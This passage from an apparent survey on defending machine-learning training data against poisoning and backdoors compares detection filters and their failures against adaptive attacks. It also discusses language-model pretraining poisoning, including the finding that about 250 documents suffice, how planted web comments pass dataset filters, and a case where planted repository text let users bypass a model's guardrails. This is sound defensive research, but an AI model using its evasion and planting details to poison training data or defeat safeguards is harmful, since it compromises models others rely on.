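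The success rates in the table come from models trained without a filter. The attack in the top row succeeds 99% of the time, but Isolation Forest removes all its poison, so it would presumably fail against a defender who uses that filter. Most of the poison from the stealthier triggers would survive, but Utomo and colleagues don't report how well those attacks work after filtering. They also changed the recorded features without building working programs, so some of these triggers could be harder to use in practice.

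Severi and colleagues designed the 2021 method in the table to keep the trigger consistent with real harmless programs. Isolation Forest detected almost none of its poison, but the attack was weaker than the one using rare values on both datasets. Similarly, the stealthier trigger for network traffic described earlier got more poison through the filter but worked less well. A filter that attackers can evade may still help by forcing them to use a weaker attack, but an attack that succeeds 70% or 80% of the time is still dangerous.

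Computing power is hardly an obstacle to these attacks. The fastest of the three by Koh and colleagues raised the error on Enron to 17% in 27 seconds, and the slowest took just under five hours.

### Combining detectors

Poison designed to pass one detector may fail another. The loss filter, for example, caught the attack by Steinhardt and colleagues. Adding detectors would probably help less against the newer attacks, because Koh and colleagues designed them to pass all five filters. They ran the filters one at a time and don't report a test of a combined filter. A combined filter could also remove more data, up to 25% if each of the five filters removes 5%.

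Combining detectors helps little if they all rely on the same assumption. In the test by Qi and colleagues, four detectors together would have found at most about 20% of the poison from the blended attack and 10% from the patch attack, even if no two had found the same image.

Combining detectors with opposite assumptions seems more promising. Poison in tight groups gets past the neighbour score, but Gulciftci and Gursoy's detector flags examples that are unusually close together. An attacker who faced both would have fewer options, because the poison could be neither too isolated nor too dense. The defender would also lose some clean data, since newsletters and other mass mailings form dense groups too.

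### Randomising the filter

An attacker can tailor poison less precisely to a filter that changes unpredictably. But choosing at random among the five detectors that Koh and colleagues tested would help a defender very little, because the poison those researchers made passes each of them.

Randomising the training procedure has slightly better support. In some tests, the attacker guessed wrongly about the loss function or the way the model was trained, which is similar to facing a defender who keeps these choices secret. These tests suggest that unpredictable training could strengthen a loss filter but would do little for detectors that don't use the model. Koh and colleagues also expect attackers to respond by leaving a wider safety margin, so that their poison passes under several possible models. The loss filter's recovery therefore may not last, though the wider margin might make the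 attack less effective.

### How to test a filter

Koh and colleagues conclude that "simple data sanitization defenses fail" and that researchers should test defences against attackers who try to evade them. In a useful test, the attacker knows the defender's detector, the features it measures and its approximate threshold. Ideally, someone other than the filter's designer should create the attack, since the designer has little incentive to find the strongest attack.

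The test should also continue until the final model has been trained. Utomo and colleagues warn that attack success alone can be misleading, because a filter may remove most of the poison before retraining. The true positive rate isn't enough either, since a few missed examples can keep an attack working. The most informative figures are the attack's success rate after filtering and retraining and the share of clean data the filter removed.

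Filters need to be tested at more than one poisoning rate and on more than one network. SPECTRE's results against the adaptive attacks depended on the amount of poison, and spectral signatures' true positive rate on the frequency attack ranged from 6% to 45% across three networks. Averaging results over many attacks can also hide the attack that gets past the filter, which is the one a real attacker will use.

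Even a good adaptive test gives only a lower limit on the damage. Hammoud and Ghanem found that compressing images before they reach the model disabled their backdoor almost completely. Evaluators who stopped there would have approved the defence. But when Hammoud and Ghanem prepared the attack for compression, it still worked more than 80% of the time, even when compression was strong enough to reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary images by 10 points.

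For this reason, Koh and colleagues consider a proof the best kind of evidence, provided it states clearly what the attacker can do. Steinhardt and colleagues calculated limits of this kind, but these can't guarantee protection for the spam or film-review classifiers. Koh and colleagues also suggest changing the model's loss function. An SVM's loss has no upper limit, so a few poisoned examples can have a very large influence. If a defender could minimise the number of errors directly, an attacker who controlled 3% of the data could add only about 3 percentage points to the training error. By comparison, Koh and colleagues' attack on Enron added 21 points to the test error. But minimising errors directly is computationally hard in general, and loss functions that approximate it may give the attacker new ways to steer training towards a bad model.

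## Can a filter tell poison from rare but legitimate data?

Poison can be hard to tell from clean data, both because attackers can disguise it and because some clean data resemble it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a rare natural feature.

### Triggers that nobody planted

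Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of the cat photos in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on the altered dataset was more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a photo of something else. A cat in a hat is an unusual picture, but its label is correct and an honest photographer could have taken it, so it isn't obvious that a filter should remove it.

Some triggers work without any change to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photo can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes the label "deer" more likely. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts for most kinds of planted backdoor, in both image and language models. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) identifies everyday objects in ImageNet and Open Images that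 could serve as triggers if someone relabelled the photos containing them.

Classical methods for removing outliers avoid this problem by assuming that clean data have a known shape, such as a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, so every backdoor detector needs some other assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues point out how each can fail. Some detectors assume that poison forms a separate group in a network's representations, but adaptive attacks can prevent this. Detectors that expect a small trigger can miss a large one, such as a hat. Others assume that poison doesn't help the model with clean images, but some clean-label poison does.

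### The same patch as an accident and as an attack

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his examiner's body language. Researchers use his name for models that get the right answer from an accidental pattern in the data. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, tested whether spectral signatures can find such patterns.

They put the same small grey patch into two copies of CIFAR-10. In one copy, 25% of the planes had the patch and kept their correct labels, which imitates an accident. In the other, 10% of all images had the patch and the label "airplane", as in an ordinary backdoor attack. Spectral signatures separated the backdoor images from the clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. For the patched planes, the AUROC was barely above 0.5, or chance. (The perfect score may not be typical, since the method did little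 better than chance in Tamang's test at the same poisoning rate.)

Anders and colleagues explain the difference much as Tran and colleagues would: the network needs the patch to fit the false labels, but it can classify a photo of a real plane from the plane alone.

The detector catches the attack and ignores the accident, but it may also ignore a simple clean-label backdoor, which likewise consists of correctly labelled planes with a patch. The backdoor differs from the accident only in intention, which the data don't record. A detector sensitive enough to find this kind of poison will probably react to accidents too.

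Anders and colleagues found naturally occurring accidental patterns with another method, SpRAy. It computes a heatmap of the pixels that influenced the model's decision on each image, then groups similar heatmaps within a class. In ImageNet, it flagged a watermark on photos of garbage trucks, the heads of mannequins wearing stoles, and a group of almost identical laptop pictures. But for swimming trunks, the two most distinctive groups seemed to contain valid photos, and the accidental pattern, men's upper bodies, came third, so a person still has to look at the groups and decide which are a problem.

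Even then, deleting the images may be wrong, because a watermarked photo still shows a real garbage truck. Anders and colleagues instead add the pattern to images from other classes, so it no longer predicts the label, or suppress the model's response to it.

### Looking for the strongest feature

Since a detector has to assume something, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. For them, a feature is anything an image either has or lacks, such as a hat or a red square. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average score on images with the feature when *k* other images with it are in the training set. The score measures how far the image's given label is ahead of the next most likely one. The strength of the feature is

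*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

or how much one more example helps. A working trigger has to be strong for some value of *k*. Without poison, the model doesn't follow the trigger, so *g*(0) is low, and with all the poison it does. If 500 poisoned images raise the score from −5 to 5, they add an average of 0.02 each, so the strength must reach at least 0.02 somewhere.

A natural feature could be stronger than the attacker's trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues answer that such a feature would make a better backdoor, so a defender would have no reason to remove the trigger first. This is a reasonable defence of the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature, but it means the detector isn't designed to distinguish malicious features from natural ones.

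The defender doesn't know the trigger, so the detector looks for images that help the model learn one another:

1. Train 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the suspect set.
2. For each image, fit a linear formula that predicts the networks' score on it from which images were in their training sets. The weights show how much each training image helps with each other image.
3. Search for groups of images that help one another much more than outside images do. Start with a random group and swap images in and out for as long as this improves the result. Repeat the search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes.
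4. Give each image a score based on how often it ends up in these groups, and remove the 10% with the highest scores.

Poisoned examples can evade a loss filter when training on some of them lowers the loss on the others, but this method uses that same effect to detect them. Khaddaj and colleagues proved that an exact search would find all the poisoned images and no others if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every other feature and the linear formulas are accurate. But an exact search takes too long and requires knowing the number of poisoned images, so they use the approximate search in step 3.

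They tested the detector in eight settings on CIFAR-10. The table gives five of them and shows accuracy on test images with the trigger, so higher is better. ISPL is an earlier method that assumes poison doesn't help the model classify clean images. The simple clean-label attack only adds a trigger to correctly labelled images, while the other clean-label attack makes further changes to the images.

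| Attack | No filter | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 1.5% poison | 19.9% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| False labels, 5% | 12.9% | 13.6% | not reported | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Clean-label, 1.5% | 75.6% | 85.4% | 80.7% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| Clean-label, 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Simple clean-label, 10% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 52.3% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

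The new detector kept accuracy between 83% and 85% in all eight settings. ISPL did slightly better in six of them, so the new detector's main advantage is against the simple clean-label attack, which most resembles an accident. The detector also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. If 1.5% of a dataset is poisoned, removing 10% of the dataset means that at least 8.5% of it is clean data discarded needlessly.

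The assumption also failed at first in the second setting. Training on half of the suspect set included so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. Training on 30% instead fixed this. But Khaddaj and colleagues found the cause by examining images they knew to be poisoned, which a defender can't do. A clean dataset also has a strongest feature, and the filter would presumably remove images that contain it.

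### What the model loses with rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why unusual examples can be valuable. A class such as "bird" contains many subgroups, which differ in species, viewpoint and background. Some are so rare that the training set has only one example of them. Learning that example noticeably improves accuracy if the subgroup makes up about 1/*n* of all data, where *n* is the number of training examples, but is almost useless if the subgroup is far rarer. It's impossible to tell from a single example which case applies, so an accurate model has to learn both kinds.

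Feldman calculates how much error increases when a model doesn't fit rare examples, using a distribution in which the *i*-th most common of 50,000 subgroups has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. In a training set of 50,000, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. With ten equally large classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a model that doesn't fit these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher. A filter that deleted them all would have a similar effect.

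Feldman measures how much a model memorises an example as

(chance of predicting its label after training with it) − (chance after training without it).

A high value means the rest of the data doesn't predict the example's label. Many filters, including the deep *k*-nearest-neighbours filter and META-SIFT, treat this kind of mismatch as a sign of poisoning, so they could reject the rare examples that the model can learn only by training on them.

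Experiments support the theory. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang estimated which examples networks had memorised in MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Removing those examples reduced test accuracy more than removing the same number at random. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites similar evidence from language tasks but cautions that some of the theory may not apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model may also benefit from combining what it memorises from several rare examples.

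But deleting unusual examples isn't always harmful. If a mislabelled example belongs to a common subgroup, a model can learn the correct label from the other examples, and Feldman notes that memorising the wrong label can hurt it. Deleting a mislabelled photo of a common bird is therefore safer than deleting the only photo of a rare one.

### Unequal losses across groups

A filter with a low false positive rate can still greatly reduce a model's accuracy on a small group. Suppose a filter removes 1% of the clean data, and that 1% is all the data from one rare group. If accuracy on the group then falls from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points, which a developer might not notice.

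*Like Oil and Water* (2025) measured this kind of unequal removal by testing EPIc, a defence that drops outliers during training, on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which some combinations of bird and background are rare. EPIc removed almost all the poison, but it also removed legitimate images from under-represented groups more often than from well-represented ones. Accuracy fell on the group with the worst results, and the overall accuracy was misleadingly high.

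Attackers may also try to make a model unfair instead of inaccurate. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) found that such attacks still clearly reduced accuracy or fairness when the defender used either a nearest-neighbour filter or Sever, a filter based on robust statistics. The paper proposes removing suspicious examples from one subgroup of one class at a time and checking each retrained model on clean validation data. This would show the defender which removals do harm, but it requires trusted data and a record of who belongs to which group.

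### Limiting the harm without finding all the poison

A defender using robust statistics tries to limit the poison's total effect, and so doesn't need to tell every poisoned example from rare but legitimate data. The basic guarantee assumes that clean data have bounded covariance, meaning their variance is at most some number σ² in every direction.

Suppose σ is 1 and 1% of the data is poison, all of it at a distance *D* from the clean average. The poison moves the average by 0.01 × *D* and adds about 0.01 × *D*² to the variance in the direction of the poison. To move the average by 0.5, the poison would have to be at a distance of 50, which would add about 25 to a variance that should be at most 1. The defender can detect this increase without knowing which examples are poisoned. At a distance of 10, the poison adds only about 1 to the variance, which is harder to notice, but it moves the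 average by only 0.1.

In general, if a share ε of the data is poison and the variance stays close to normal, the poison can't move the average by much more than σ√ε. This limit doesn't depend on the number of features. In the previous section's example with 5,116 features, the centroid filter missed poison 72 units away. That poison would have raised the variance in its direction from 1 to more than 140.

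A legitimate group that made up 1% of the data and lay 10 units away would add as much variance as the poison. The defender can't tell the two apart, but keeping or deleting the group changes the average by only about 0.1.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, apply this idea to training. Each example has a gradient, a vector that describes how changing the model's parameters would change its loss. Training normally stops when the average gradient is close to zero, so poison affects the result by shifting this average. Sever works as follows:

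1. Train the model in the usual way on the current data.
2. Compute the gradient ∇*f*ᵢ of every example and subtract the average gradient ∇̂.
3. Find the direction *v* in which these centred gradients vary most.
4. Score each example by τᵢ = ((∇*f*ᵢ − ∇̂) · *v*)².
5. If the scores are small enough in total, stop. Otherwise, draw a random threshold between 0 and the highest score, remove the examples that reach it, and return to step 1.

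The score is computed as in spectral signatures, but from gradients instead of representations. Because the threshold is random, an example with half the highest score has a 50% chance of removal. In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version that removes a fixed share of the examples in each of a few rounds.

Each round of Sever either removes poison or shows that the average gradient is close to its true value on clean data. In the second case, Sever can stop even if poison remains, because the remaining poison can't shift the average much. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that if the clean gradients have bounded covariance, the clean data's average gradient at the final parameters is close to zero with probability at least 90%, with an error proportional to σ√ε. For many simpler models, this means the average loss on clean data is close to the lowest possible.

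Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on the Enron emails with attacks generated by Koh and colleagues' method. At 1% poison, the strongest attack raised the SVM's error from 3% to 7.3% under Sever, compared with between 13.4% and 20.5% under the other defences. At 3% poison, the highest error under Sever was 13.5%. Some poisoned emails had a gradient of zero because the model already fitted them, and Sever could detect them only after removing others. A third round of removal reduced the error to at most 7.4% for the six attacks that had caused the high errors. The researchers chose the strongest of many variants of an existing attack, so an attack designed for Sever might do better.

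When a drug-design dataset contained little poison, every filter tested produced a better model than training on clean data did. The filters may have done this by removing a few natural outliers, which would mean that deleting unusual clean data can help.

The guarantee covers the average loss on clean data. A model with a backdoor can keep that loss low, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a backdoor. It also gives little assurance about a group too small to affect the average. The bounded-covariance assumption may be too optimistic, because real data often vary a great deal in a few directions. SPECTRE addresses a similar problem in representations.

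### When detection is possible in principle

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, study when a backdoor can exist. They consider two-class problems in which the attacker adds mislabelled examples with a trigger and the learner finds a model that fits the training data as well as possible. Whether a backdoor can exist depends on what they call memorization capacity, the number of separate sets of unusual inputs to which a model could give any labels without changing its answers on ordinary data.

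For example, a linear spam filter can give any weight to a word that never occurs in ordinary mail without changing its decisions on ordinary mail, so an attacker can use that word as a backdoor trigger. Manoj and Blum proved that a successful attack exists if the capacity is at least 1 for the triggers available to the attacker, and that none exists if it is 0. The number of poisoned examples the attack needs doesn't grow with the amount of clean data, so the poisoning rate can be tiny. This is another reason a guarantee based on the poisoning rate, like Sever's, doesn't rule out backdoors.

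They also proved that filtering out backdoors is nearly equivalent to learning a model that resists them. If a filter removes enough of the poison, even if not all of it, the defender can train a resistant model on the remaining data. Conversely, a resistant model would tend to disagree with the false labels, which helps the defender find them.

The proof requires plenty of clean data, a limit on the complexity of the learning problem, and a defender who knows the set of possible triggers. The poisoning rate can be at most one third for going from a filter to a model, and at most one sixth for going from a model to a filter. Even then, the calculation may take too long to be practical.

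Detecting poison is harder without knowledge of the attack. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved that no detector can work against every possible attacker unless the data can take only a very small number of values. They stress that detectors can still work in specific situations, as long as they rely on some assumption about the attacker, stated or not.

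*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves a similar result for detecting inputs unlike the training data. No detector can be guaranteed to work in every case if the possible inputs form arbitrarily many separate regions and almost any division of those regions into normal and abnormal could be the true one. Defenders can avoid this limit by ruling out some of the divisions, for instance by using what they know about legitimate mail.

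These results don't mean that every backdoor is undetectable. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) studies backdoors that no efficient test could find, under a cryptographic assumption, but the attacker has to edit the model's parameters directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through false labels can't get the same protection. The model has to learn to recognise the trigger from the poisoned examples, so a defender with access to the model and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can learn to recognise it too. But a filter is usually still looking for such examples, so this result mainly helps a defender who has already found some of the poison.

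## Do these filters work on the training data of language models?

Researchers tested most of the filters described so far on images, emails or network traffic, usually in datasets where every example belongs to a class. A language model does most of its learning in pretraining, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text, much of it from the public web. Its developers then fine-tune it on a far smaller set of instructions and responses.

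Pretraining text has no class labels, which many detectors need. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, for example, look for an odd group within a class. Without classes, they would have to treat recipes, court rulings, source code and forum arguments as one group, and the differences between them would probably hide a few hundred poisoned documents. Developers can sort documents by topic first, but the corpus will still contain many legitimate documents that resemble nothing else in it.

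Many detectors also need a trial model, and a full trial run for a large language model could take as much compute as the real one. A trial run on a small sample would take less, but the sample might not contain enough poison for the model to learn the backdoor, and detectors that use representations need the model to have learned it. If 250 documents in a corpus are poisoned, a 1% sample contains two or three of them. Anti-backdoor learning tracks the loss over 20 passes through the data, but pretraining usually goes through most documents only once or a few times.

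### A constant number of poisoned documents

Earlier research on poisoning pretraining data assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers need that much. In this study, by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, planted documents made models produce gibberish after a trigger.

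The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each setting, 72 in all.

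The researchers measured the backdoor by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training for every model size.

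The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked about equally well on both, so the number of poisoned documents seems to matter much more than their share. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data. It probably also helps that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so clean data doesn't contradict what the model learns about it. Manoj and Blum's proof about two-class problems is consistent with this explanation.

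When the amount of poisoned text stays constant, a filter's precision falls as the dataset grows. Suppose a filter removes 99% of the poisoned text and 1% of the clean text. For every poisoned token it removed, it would discard about 290 clean tokens from the smallest model's training data and about 6,300 from the 13-billion-parameter model's. The filter's error rates are the same in both cases, but with the larger dataset people could no longer check what it flags.

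Two further experiments supported the main result. In one, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. In the other, they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

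However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. In its summary, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The researchers also didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training, and they consider earlier evidence on this inconclusive. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

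The study didn't test a data filter either. Documents that end in gibberish should be among the easier kinds of poison to find, so the study is better evidence of how little poison it takes to compromise a model than of how much gets past a filter.

### How much planted text reaches the training set

Anthropic points out that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into the training data, and less by the number of documents they needed. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that this happened outside a laboratory in 2025, when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories used to train DeepSeek R1. Users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails.

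A single success doesn't show how often planted text gets through. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated this for comments on web pages. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the chances of passing each stage between a web page and a finished training set:

P(included) = P(page accepts the text) × P(text extraction keeps it) × P(filters keep it).

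They started with 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real websites, they edited archived copies of these pages, replacing existing comments with short planted questions and answers. They then ran the pages through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models.

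| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| English-language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

About 0.13% of attempts to get a poisoned document into the training data would succeed. For comparison, all of Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. At a 0.13% success rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting.

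The last three stages removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments and 92.8% of the same kind of pages with their original comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues didn't find significant. The filters removed the planted text mostly because they remove most pages with comments. They were hardly better than chance at detecting poison, which isn't surprising, because their designers built them to find well-written English.

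Other data-preparation steps can stop more poison than these filters. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In the HALFLIFE tests, rewriting removed poison made of gibberish or repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived. Text from automatically placed advertisements didn't reach the training data, because the tools that extract text from web pages don't capture it.

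Graf and colleagues also trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to the answer the attacker wanted, so 50% means no preference. The table shows the results for the largest model.

| Poisoned share of tokens | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
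| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The lowest poisoning rate corresponds to about 520,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the study by Souly and colleagues. This rate shifted the largest model by 11 percentage points but the smallest, with 65 million parameters, by only 3. The difference fits the idea that the number of poisoned tokens matters, because the same rate gave the largest model 20 times as many.

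Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. A backdoor might last longer than a general preference, since ordinary fine-tuning data rarely contains the trigger.

The 0.13% estimate comes from one set of filters, and other developers may use stricter ones. The estimate may also be too high because websites can block automated comments in ways that an archived page doesn't show. But developers of open datasets publish their filters, so an attacker could check in advance which text passes.

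Graf and colleagues suggest filters that use features other than document quality. A developer could remove comments before extracting the text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments as riskier. These features would be harder for an attacker to change by rewording the poison. But removing all comments would also discard a lot of ordinary conversation.

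### Is a 99.9% true positive rate enough?

Banerjee and Aarne estimate how accurate a filter would have to be for a much larger model. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, about 287,000 tokens in total, are enough for a backdoor. If a filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker has to plant 1,000 times as much, or 287 million tokens. A model with 5 trillion parameters would train on about 100 trillion tokens at the usual 20 per parameter, so the poison would be just 0.00029% of the data.

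The figure for document length seems too low. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens, which raises the total to 420 million. The table repeats the calculation with their figure.

| True positive rate | Documents to plant | Tokens | Share of 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00000042% |
| 90% | 2,500 | 4.2 million | 0.0000042% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 42 million | 0.000042% |
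| 99.9% | 250,000 | 420 million | 0.00042% |

This correction doesn't change the conclusion, but some of the other assumptions matter much more, especially the assumption that the count stays constant as the training data grows. The largest experiment used 260 billion training tokens, and the estimate extends the assumption to 100 trillion, nearly 400 times as many. If the attacker instead needed the same share of the data as in the 13-billion-parameter model, about 160 million poisoned tokens would have to survive the filter, and the attacker would have to plant about 160 billion. The experiments suggest a constant count, but nobody has tested it at anything like this scale.

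The estimate also assumes that each poisoned document has the same independent 0.1% chance of getting through. Documents from one attack are likely to resemble one another, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. A filter with an average true positive rate of 99.9% across many attacks could miss one attack completely, and that attack might then need only 250 documents. If the filter detects an attack, planting 1,000 times as many similar documents might not help the attacker, and the repetition could make them easier to find.

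Banerjee and Aarne also acknowledge the simplifying assumption that their filter removes no clean data. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would remove a trillion clean tokens along with the 420 million poisoned ones. Developers already discard most of the text they crawl, so they might accept this loss if it doesn't fall mainly on rare languages or subjects.

Even if the estimate is right, such a filter would make the attack much harder. To get 250,000 documents past the ordinary quality filters at the HALFLIFE inclusion rate, an attacker would have to target about 190 million pages instead of 190,000. But this applies only to attacks made through comments. Anthropic notes that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

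An attacker who doesn't know the filter also can't tell in advance whether the poison will pass. Anthropic thinks defenders have somewhat of an advantage because they can inspect the data after the attacker has chosen the poison. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping filters secret. Secrecy may help, but Koh and colleagues warn that it stops helping once attackers learn how the filters work.

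### Anomaly detectors on fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data should be easier to filter because a set may have only a few thousand examples, often on one subject, and a trial run takes little compute. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested detectors on fine-tuning data made up of mathematics problems and their solutions. Their attack aims to make the finished model reveal training questions that other people contributed. The poisoned examples contain no harmful or badly written text.

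The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tried three anomaly detectors designed for text. CVDD learns representations of normal text, DATE trains a model on prediction tasks based on the text, and SIK looks for unusual points among embeddings (vectors that represent texts). They ran each detector on the instructions, the responses or both, and flagged the most suspicious 2% of examples. They also asked a large language model to judge each example for relevance, safety, privacy and a few other qualities.

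The table gives the true positive rate, then the precision.

| Detector | Instructions | Responses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0% / 0% | 38.8% / 36.9% | 14.3% / 13.6% |
| DATE | 40.0% / 2.0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| SIK | 0% / 0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Language-model judge | not tested | not tested | 4.1% / 1.7% |

Five of the nine combinations of detector and text found no poison. Flagging 2% of the examples at random would have found about two poisoned ones, so SIK's best result was no better than chance. The judge did no better either, since only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, compared with about 1.9% of all the examples. DATE's 40% is probably less impressive than it looks, because Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate texts before running the detectors, which may have left only a few distinct poisoned instructions to find.

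CVDD did best when given only the responses. One likely reason is that the poisoned responses are mathematics problems instead of solutions. Adding the instructions cut its true positive rate by more than half, much as irrelevant features hid the signal in the earlier calculations. The judge's weakness was that it assessed one example at a time, and a request for a mathematics problem followed by a sensible problem is a good example on its own.

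Even the best detector would probably not have stopped the attack. It missed about 61 of the 100 poisoned examples, and in another test on the same dataset, 50 were enough to raise the share of other people's questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word from 2.4% to 8.8%. The comparison is indirect because Furukawa and Oprea don't report an attack on a model trained after filtering.

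These results cover one attack on one dataset, and none of the detectors was designed to find poison. A defender who already knew about the attack could check whether the data contains an unusually large number of requests to write a question.

### Comparing images with their captions

Some language models also learn from images paired with text. Poison that links an image to the wrong idea may disturb the relationship between the two, so a filter can check that relationship as well. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built *TraceGuard*, a filter that does this with frozen encoders, so the defender doesn't have to train a trial model. They reason that an attacker can make each pair look plausible, but the poisoned pairs still have to push the model in the same direction, which may leave a shared pattern in the data.

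TraceGuard measures six features. The first two check whether an example's image neighbours also have similar texts, and whether its text neighbours also have similar images. The next two measure how much the image and text neighbourhoods disagree. The fifth counts how often a phrase from the text occurs in the whole dataset, and the sixth checks whether the text fits the neighbouring images better when a phrase is left out.

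The filter then decides what to remove:

1. Combine the features into five rankings of all examples, from most to least suspicious.
2. Count how many of the rankings place each example in their top 10%.
3. Choose one ranking whose top examples also do well in the others.
4. Choose the share *p* of that ranking to treat as suspicious by maximising *p* × (*c* − 2). Here *c* is the average count from step 2 inside the suspicious group minus the average outside it.
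5. Look for uncommon phrases that many suspicious examples share, or for a sharp drop in the feature values near the top. Use these to form alternative groups, and remove the group with the highest *c* among those that qualify. If no alternative qualifies, remove the original group.

Suppose the top 5% of examples appear in an average of 4.5 rankings and the next 5% in 1.5. For the top 5%, *c* is about 4.2 and the formula gives 0.05 × 2.2 = 0.11. For the top 10%, *c* is about 2.8 and it gives 0.08. The filter therefore chooses the smaller group. This lets it adjust how much data it removes without knowing the poisoning rate.

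Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The next-best filter in the comparison removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. The table shows some individual results.

| Attack | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | 100% | 4.7% | 91.4% | 3.2% |
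| MP-Nav | 100% | 4.5% | 94.3% | 0.7% |
| PoisonedEncoder | 100% | 10.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Text-guided backdoor | 100% | 5.3% | 31.1% | 0.9% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 91.3% | 4.1% | 93.1% | 94.0% |

TraceGuard detected more than 90% of the poison from ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack worked as well as before. In a separate test, removing only the poison that the filter detected left the attack working 79% of the time, while removing all the poison reduced its success rate to 1.6%.

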